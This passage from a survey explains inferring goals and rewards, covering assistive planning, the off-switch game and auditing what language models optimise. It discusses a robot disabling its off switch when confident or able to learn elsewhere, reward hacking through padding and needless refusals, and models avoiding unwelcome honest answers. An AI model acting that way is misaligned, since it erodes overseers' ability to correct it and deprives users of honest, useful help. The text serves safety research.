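| How the observer chose environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
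|---|---|---|
| By information, without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By information, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Seeing the expert in several environments matters most when the environments are evenly varied, and cycling through them then works almost as well as choosing among them. Choosing is clearly better when the environments are unevenly varied. The version without a warm-up did best in both cases, although the proof doesn't cover it.

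The difference was larger with sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, choosing mazes by information did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't prefer any of the ordinary squares to the others.

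These results assume that the observer knows how reliable the expert is. If the assumed reliability is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error that grows with how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

### Helping while the task is under way

A helper often has to act before the person has finished, when it may have seen only part of their plan and received only an ambiguous request. If someone walking towards a door with their arms full says "Can you get that?", a helper needs both the words and the movement to understand what they want.

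In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first studied this from an outside observer's position. They showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together to fetch one of four gems. Half of the viewers also saw the human's instruction to the robot. A Bayesian model's inferences correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' when both had the instruction, and at 0.93 when neither did. Both the people and the model inferred the right goal sooner when they had the instruction.

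Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned the observer into a helper. Their method, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal g and works out a joint plan π for both parties. The person then carries out their own part and may mention a few important steps of the plan aloud. The posterior is

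P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g) P(π | g) Π_t P(person's actionₜ | π) P(wordsₜ | π).

A language model estimates the last factor, which is how likely someone is to use those words when asking for those steps. A planner computes the action probabilities using softmax with an uncertain β.

The formula leaves out the helper's own actions because they aren't evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the person could reach one gem alone but would need help with another. Under a joint plan, the helper waits at each step with probability 0.9 if the person wants the first gem and 0.1 if they want the second. A helper that hadn't yet decided what to do might wait for two steps. If it treated its own waiting as evidence, it would conclude with odds of 81 to 1 that the person didn't need help, and it would keep waiting.

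CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals and plans in the posterior. This action can be useful even when the goal remains unclear. In one problem, the person asked for a red door to be unlocked when there were two, and CLIPS unlocked the only one that gave access to both of the likely gems. In another, the person asked for one red key but would need two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetched both.

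Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems in a maze with keys and doors, and on 25 household tasks such as setting a table. One hundred people also judged the maze problems. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal, the share of its chosen forms of help that were right, and the length of the resulting plans relative to those of CLIPS.

| | Probability of true goal | Right kind of help | Relative plan length |
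|---|---|---|---|
| **Maze** | | | |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading of the words | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| **Household tasks** | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading of the words | – | 0.64 | 1.48 |

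With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little. Combining the actions with the words still raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.74, because the actions helped to show which key or door the person meant. The researchers designed the problems to contain such ambiguities, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary conversation. The people being helped were also simulated and followed a sensible joint plan. GPT-4V was an early language model that could take in images, and its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

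CLIPS never asks the person to clarify what they meant. Each cost it averages assumes that the helper will act from then on as if it knew the goal, so the calculation gives no value to gaining more information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over possible future beliefs instead, which would give the helper a reason to ask.

### Proposals that a user can check

Zhu and colleagues use this kind of planning for assistants that propose changes, such as edits to a program. Each proposal may improve the work, and the user's response is evidence about what they want and how much they mind checking changes.

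The proposals that users are most likely to accept are usually not the most informative. Suppose a change of size d improves the work by d and takes the user 0.5d² of effort to check. With κ = 1, the user accepts a change of size 2 half the time. The best change to propose for learning how much the user minds checking has size 3. The user accepts it only 18% of the time, but the response is about three times as informative as the response to a change of size 2. Small changes are poor tests because anyone can check them easily, and users reject very large ones almost regardless of how much they mind checking.

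Zhu and colleagues' assistant looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible response would change its beliefs. They tested it with simulated users on a map where a shared corridor led to four branches, one of which ended at the user's goal. The assistant had five proposals to reach it. When large changes were hard to check, it succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that learned about the user but planned only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and one that knew the user's preferences from the start succeeded in 99%. When large changes were easier to check, the new method had no advantage.

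A smaller task shows that the gain comes from anticipating how a response will change the assistant's beliefs. The assistant could make two proposals, and could either suggest one of two final goals at once or suggest an intermediate step first. It always suggested an intermediate step first and succeeded 81.5% of the time. Another assistant also looked two proposals ahead, but assumed that its beliefs would stay the same after the first response. It always suggested a final goal at once and succeeded 55.5% of the time, about as often as an assistant that didn't look ahead at all.

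### A reason to leave the off switch alone

The same value of information can give a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can take an action with unknown utility U without waiting for the person's response, which amounts to disabling the off switch. It can also switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

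A rational person lets the robot proceed only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse than that option, and it is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose the robot on the desk can only throw the papers away or leave them. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.9. If it waits, the owner lets it throw away scrap and stops it otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The difference of 1 is the expected harm that the owner's veto would prevent, 0.05 × 20. A robot that planned using only the average reward and ignored the information in the owner's decision would find no benefit in waiting.

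People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person whose errors become rarer as more is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot act, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a decision that depends on the person's real interests. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random.

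If a robot is certain of U, the first term disappears, so the robot has a reason to wait only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robot not to wait in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The robot has less reason to wait as it learns. If its belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a perfectly rational person's veto is worth 0.083. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.004, so human error matters more. When the desk robot is 95% sure that the papers are scrap, it should wait even if its owner makes the wrong decision a third of the time. When it is 99.9% sure, it should act without waiting even if the owner errs only once in 100 decisions.

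One reply is that the owner loses little if the robot's confidence is justified. The value of waiting is the harm that the veto would prevent, so it is small only when the robot expects to do little harm. The owner may also know facts that the robot doesn't, for example that one of the papers has a phone number on the back. A robot that allows for this will remain uncertain about U even after it has learned the owner's tastes.

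This reply depends on the posterior being well calibrated. AVRIL's posterior was far too narrow, and assuming too high a β made the observer on the small grid overconfident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the person is not fully rational, and warns against machine-learning models that leave out uncertainty.

Giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence justifies would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

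Another problem is that the robot may have sources of information other than the person. If it could scan the papers and work out for itself whether the owner needs them, it might disable the switch, scan them and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that deference therefore depends on what else the robot can learn from, as well as on how well calibrated it is.

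The most serious difficulty arises when the prior excludes the true utility function, because no evidence can then raise its probability above zero. Suppose the desk robot considers only utility functions under which loose papers are scrap. It expects no benefit from waiting, and if the owner ever makes mistakes, it expects a loss. When the owner reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as an error, however much the owner protests.

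The robot could reserve some probability for utilities outside its list, as the observer did on the small grid. If the owner errs 5% of the time, a probability of just over 0.5% that throwing the papers away would lower the owner's utility by 20 is enough to make waiting worthwhile. But if the listed candidates predict the owner's everyday behaviour much better than the reserve does, the reserved probability may fall below this level before anything important happens. A wrong decision model can have the same effect, even if the true utility function is on the list.

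Other researchers prefer that deference not depend on what the machine has inferred. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, and that building such a machine is itself difficult. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown and updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee deference in a version of the off-switch game where the person and the machine observe different things.

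*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the framework of a machine helping a person whose preferences it doesn't know, but adds a shutdown command that works like an emergency stop. The utility of obeying the command doesn't depend on the task. With this command, the owner could stop the desk robot even if the robot were certain that the papers were scrap, but the robot still couldn't work out why the owner had stopped it.

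## Inferring what a trained language model optimises

Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward, but the reward may favour things they did not intend, such as long answers or flattery. An observer can try to infer what the reward favours from how training changed the model's answers.

### Prompts as states and answers as actions

Most of this work treats each exchange as a one-step decision problem in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The Q-value of an answer then equals its reward, so the observer does not need a model of planning.

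The model could have written too many possible texts for an observer to calculate a softmax over all of them. Such a softmax would also have to account for the model's grammar as well as its aims. The observer therefore compares the trained model with a baseline, usually the same model before its last stage of training.

That stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, which is a program that scores answers, stands in for human judges. Training raises the language model's scores, while a penalty of strength λ keeps it close to the baseline. If the training works perfectly, the result is

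π_E(o | p) ∝ π₀(o | p) exp(R(p, o)/λ),

where π₀ and π_E are the probabilities that the baseline and the trained model give answer o to prompt p.

Suppose the baseline answers a complaint politely 40% of the time and rudely 60%, and the trained model is polite 80% of the time. The odds of a polite answer have risen from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of 6. With λ = 1, the inferred reward for a polite answer is higher than for a rude one by ln 6, or about 1.8. If the baseline had already been polite 80% of the time, the inferred difference would be zero, because the comparison shows only what the last stage of training encouraged and not the habits the model already had.

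### One reward from labelled text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to infer what language models optimise, using two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, then fitted a reward that scored non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. The best inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly.

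They also retrained the models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's rate of toxic continuations was 12.4% at the start, 6.7% after training on the original reward, and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. The larger model was a weaker test, because even the original reward lowered its rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

The sentences came with toxicity labels, so the researchers had chosen in advance which property the reward would measure. Even so, the behaviour was consistent with more than one reward. Eight of the rewards they fitted to the smaller model classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose among the rewards or combine them.

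### A posterior over rewards

Several of the same researchers then turned to the Bayesian method. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, give each answer the reward

R_θ(o) = θ · φ(o),

where φ(o) is a list of numbers that describes the text, and θ gives each number a weight. The numbers are averages of the language model's internal activations over the text. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero, so the observer starts with no opinion about which features the training rewarded.

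The evidence consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, o⁺ from the trained model and o⁻ from the baseline. The likelihood of each pair is

P(o⁺ beats o⁻ | θ) = σ(α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]),

which is the softmax rule with two options and a fixed rationality parameter α.

For example, suppose there are only two features, politeness and length, and α = 1. In one pair, the trained model's answer is 2 units more polite and 1 unit longer. A reward with weights of 1 for politeness and 0 for length gives this pair a probability of 0.88, and so does a reward with weights of 0 and 2. In a second pair, the trained model's answer is 2 units more polite and 1 unit shorter. The first reward gives this pair a probability of 0.88 again, while the second gives it 0.12. If the two rewards were equally probable before either pair was observed, the first now has a probability of 0.88.

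Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by variational inference, using a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. To track how far the posterior narrows, they sum the log variances of the weights, which gives the log-determinant of the covariance matrix. A lower value means a narrower posterior.

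They tested seven models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. For toxicity, they used prompts from a public collection called RealToxicityPrompts, answers of about 20 tokens, and a toxicity classifier as the true reward. For helpfulness, they used prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and an existing reward model. These are the results for the two Llama models:

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
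|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 77% | 73% | 73% |
| AUC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

AUC is the chance that the inferred reward scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The method recovered the toxicity reward fairly well, especially with the larger model, and the helpfulness reward less well.

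Bou and colleagues also describe the inferred probabilities as well calibrated, but the mean squared error they report for the pairs in the first column, 0.053, is hard to reconcile with the table. A wrong ranking has a squared error of at least 0.25, and a quarter of the pairs are ranked wrongly, so the mean should be at least 0.06.

The most convincing test was to retrain the baseline with the mean of the inferred posterior as its reward. Training pushes the model towards answers that score highly, so it tends to expose a reward's mistakes. The posterior from the first round failed this test because the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by saying almost nothing. With the posteriors from later rounds, the model's answers were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier.

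### Why a narrow posterior can still be wrong

On the 1B model, the log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward became more identifiable, but the share of pairs ranked correctly barely changed, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

Exact updating in stages gives the same posterior as using all the data at once, as on the small grid. So if the staged and single-round versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing comes from the approximation. If the single round used fewer pairs, the narrowing shows only that more data makes a posterior narrower.

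The log-determinant also exaggerates the change because it sums over every weight. The 1B model's internal activations have 2,048 dimensions. If each dimension has its own weight, the typical standard deviation fell from about 0.95 to 0.80. The 8B model has 4,096 dimensions, so its log-determinant of −1,285 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about 0.85. Its posterior is therefore slightly wider per weight than the 1B model's, although its log-determinant is lower.

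A posterior can also become narrow around the wrong reward. Suppose training rewarded answers of about 100 words, the baseline usually wrote 60, and the trained model writes 90. If length is the only feature, a linear reward can express "longer is better" or "shorter is better", but not "about 100 words is best". With more pairs, the observer becomes more certain that longer is better, and would expect a 500-word answer to score highly.

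Treating the weights as independent adds to the problem. If polite answers are nearly always longer, the data determine a combination of the politeness and length weights much better than either weight alone. An approximation that cannot represent this dependence will usually understate the uncertainty in each weight.

Bou and colleagues used the remaining uncertainty to look for spurious features. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, and the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with at most 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data.

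That correlation follows almost automatically from the linear model. The variance of the reward is

Var[R(o)] = Σᵢ σᵢ² φᵢ(o)²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. The features have an average of zero in the training data, so this formula is itself a measure of how far a text lies from the average. It can flag unusual text. But if a spurious feature runs through the training data, texts that contain it will look normal, and the check will miss the kind of shortcut that the observer is most likely to have learned.

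### What recovering a known reward proves

Bou and colleagues had chosen the true reward themselves, so they could check the method's answer against it. Their results show that the method can recover a reward of this kind when the observer has a suitable baseline, features that capture what the reward measures, and prompts that elicit it.

An auditor who does not know the reward cannot be sure of any of these. If a developer had also rewarded a model for recommending one company's products, prompts designed to provoke toxic answers would probably never reveal it. The inferred reward also depends only on the answer, so it gives the same refusal the same score whether or not refusing was right for the prompt.

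A trained model may not pursue the reward used to train it. A model trained to avoid toxicity may have learned to avoid insults, or just a list of rude words. If the test prompts don't distinguish between the two, an inferred reward that matches the toxicity classifier doesn't show which one the model learned.

### Finding and removing reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in its reward, for instance by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers the reward behind a change in behaviour to find such flaws.

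For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and K answers from the baseline, and fit a reward that picks out the trained model's answer. In units where λ = 1, the probability that answer i is the one from the trained model is

exp(R(p, oᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(p, oⱼ)).

This follows from the formula for perfect training. The probability that the trained model produces answer i and the baseline produces the others is exp(R(p, oᵢ)) times the baseline probabilities of all the answers, divided by a constant for the prompt. Only the exponential depends on which answer came from the trained model, so everything else cancels.

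With K = 1, the formula matches the likelihood in *The Alignment Auditor* with α = 1. That likelihood describes a choice between two answers, although the trained model never received the baseline's answer. The derivation gives it a better justification, as the probability of correctly identifying which model wrote each answer.

The reward here is a neural network with 98 million parameters, so it can represent more than a weighted sum of fixed features. It can also depend on the prompt, but the data determine it only up to a constant for each prompt. An observer can therefore use it to compare answers only when they respond to the same prompt.

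Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models, using K = 4 and 50,000 sets of answers. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original trained models. The new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

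To find the hacking, the method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the reward down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then flags any feature whose contribution to the reward on known examples of hacking is more than 2 standard deviations above normal. Suppose a feature for repetition normally adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and adds 0.3 on the hacked examples. That is 4 standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. It would not flag a feature for useful content that normally adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adds 1.1 on the hacked examples.

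In a test on padded answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. The total contribution of such features identified hacked answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule designed for this kind of hacking. In a test on excessive caution, the AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the simple rule.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This repair is useful, but it requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the problem, which a developer won't have for a kind of hacking they don't suspect.

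### Asking a model to choose between outcomes

An observer can also ask a model what it prefers, which requires no baseline. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility with mean μ(x) and variance s²(x):

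P(x chosen over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(s²(x) + s²(y))).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

A utility function described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

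Some of the inferred preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, for N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by Δb, the exchange rate is exp(Δb/a). A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 1.15 when a = 0.5. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore seem to have extreme exchange rates.

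Forced choices can also create preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. The share of stated preferences that were neutral then ranged from 48% to 100% across models.

A good overall fit can also hide local contradictions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worse to better, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version series passed this test, although the models ordered the versions correctly 97% of the time when they compared them directly.

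This test is strict because a single dip fails the whole series. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of series would pass. The results are therefore compatible with preferences that mostly go in the right direction, which Ajayi and colleagues also found with less strict measures. But coherence did not consistently rise with model size. Without extended reasoning, the pass rate was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for Mini and 41% for the full model. Reasoning raised these rates to 58%, 74% and 59%.

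*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one utility function may also fit badly because a model's repeated choices come from several orderings. Suppose a model uses each of the orderings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y a third of the time. It then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. Each ordering is coherent, but no single utility function gives all three results.

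### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

Even a coherent preference ranking may have little to do with what a model tries to achieve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) inferred the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the writing without being shown the promise.

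When a model was promised an outcome it had ranked highly, its work beat work done for a low-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons. The 95% interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect. Urging the models to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so they could have done better work.

The experiment is good evidence that these rankings don't work as incentives for writing well, but it doesn't show that they never affect behaviour. A conscientious employee may care which charity receives a prize and still do equally good work for either. Preferences might matter more when a model has to choose what to do.

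Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested choices of this kind in *AI Revealed Preferences* by having 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' results. This is also compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' results, because a model can have few cycles among unrelated options and still respond inconsistently to small improvements.

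*Alignment Revisited* (2025) had also compared the principles that models state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. But, as Wang and colleagues point out, those scenarios were hypothetical, so the models faced no consequences from their choices.

### Long tasks and objectives nobody planted

A model that works as an agent may take hundreds of actions before it finishes a task. Comparing it with a baseline then gives, for each action,

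λ ln[π_E(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of the state under the same penalty. To get from these differences to rewards, the observer again needs a model of planning and faces the ambiguity of potential shaping. If an agent starts a task by collecting passwords, the ratio may show that training encouraged this, but not whether it rewarded having passwords or something the agent could do with them.

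Few researchers have tried to infer rewards from how language-model agents behave on long tasks. Okcu and colleagues inferred values from such an agent's moves, but only on a small grid. Sapora and colleagues also tested their method on longer trajectories, including tasks on Android phones, but were not studying the language model's own aims.

Two of the 2026 studies come closest to finding an objective that nobody had planted. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. For example, nearly all the models preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write about anything. This may be a lasting preference, or the models may favour prompts that lead to text they were already likely to produce. The study ranks tasks by how often models choose them, but doesn't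 identify an objective behind the choices.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) studied how a model's answers change during training. Their method uses a language model to compare answers from successive stages and propose descriptions of what is changing, such as "more concise". It keeps the description that best explains the reward scores, then searches for another that explains what is left. With popular open-source reward models, the resulting lists captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study, they found that a reward model was making a language model more likely to discuss illegal acts, in addition to producing the intended behaviour.

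The researchers had not built this side effect into the test. But the method uses the reward scores and saved copies of the model from throughout its training, so it explains a reward that the observer can already query. None of these studies recovers an objective that nobody planted from a finished model's behaviour alone and then confirms it independently.
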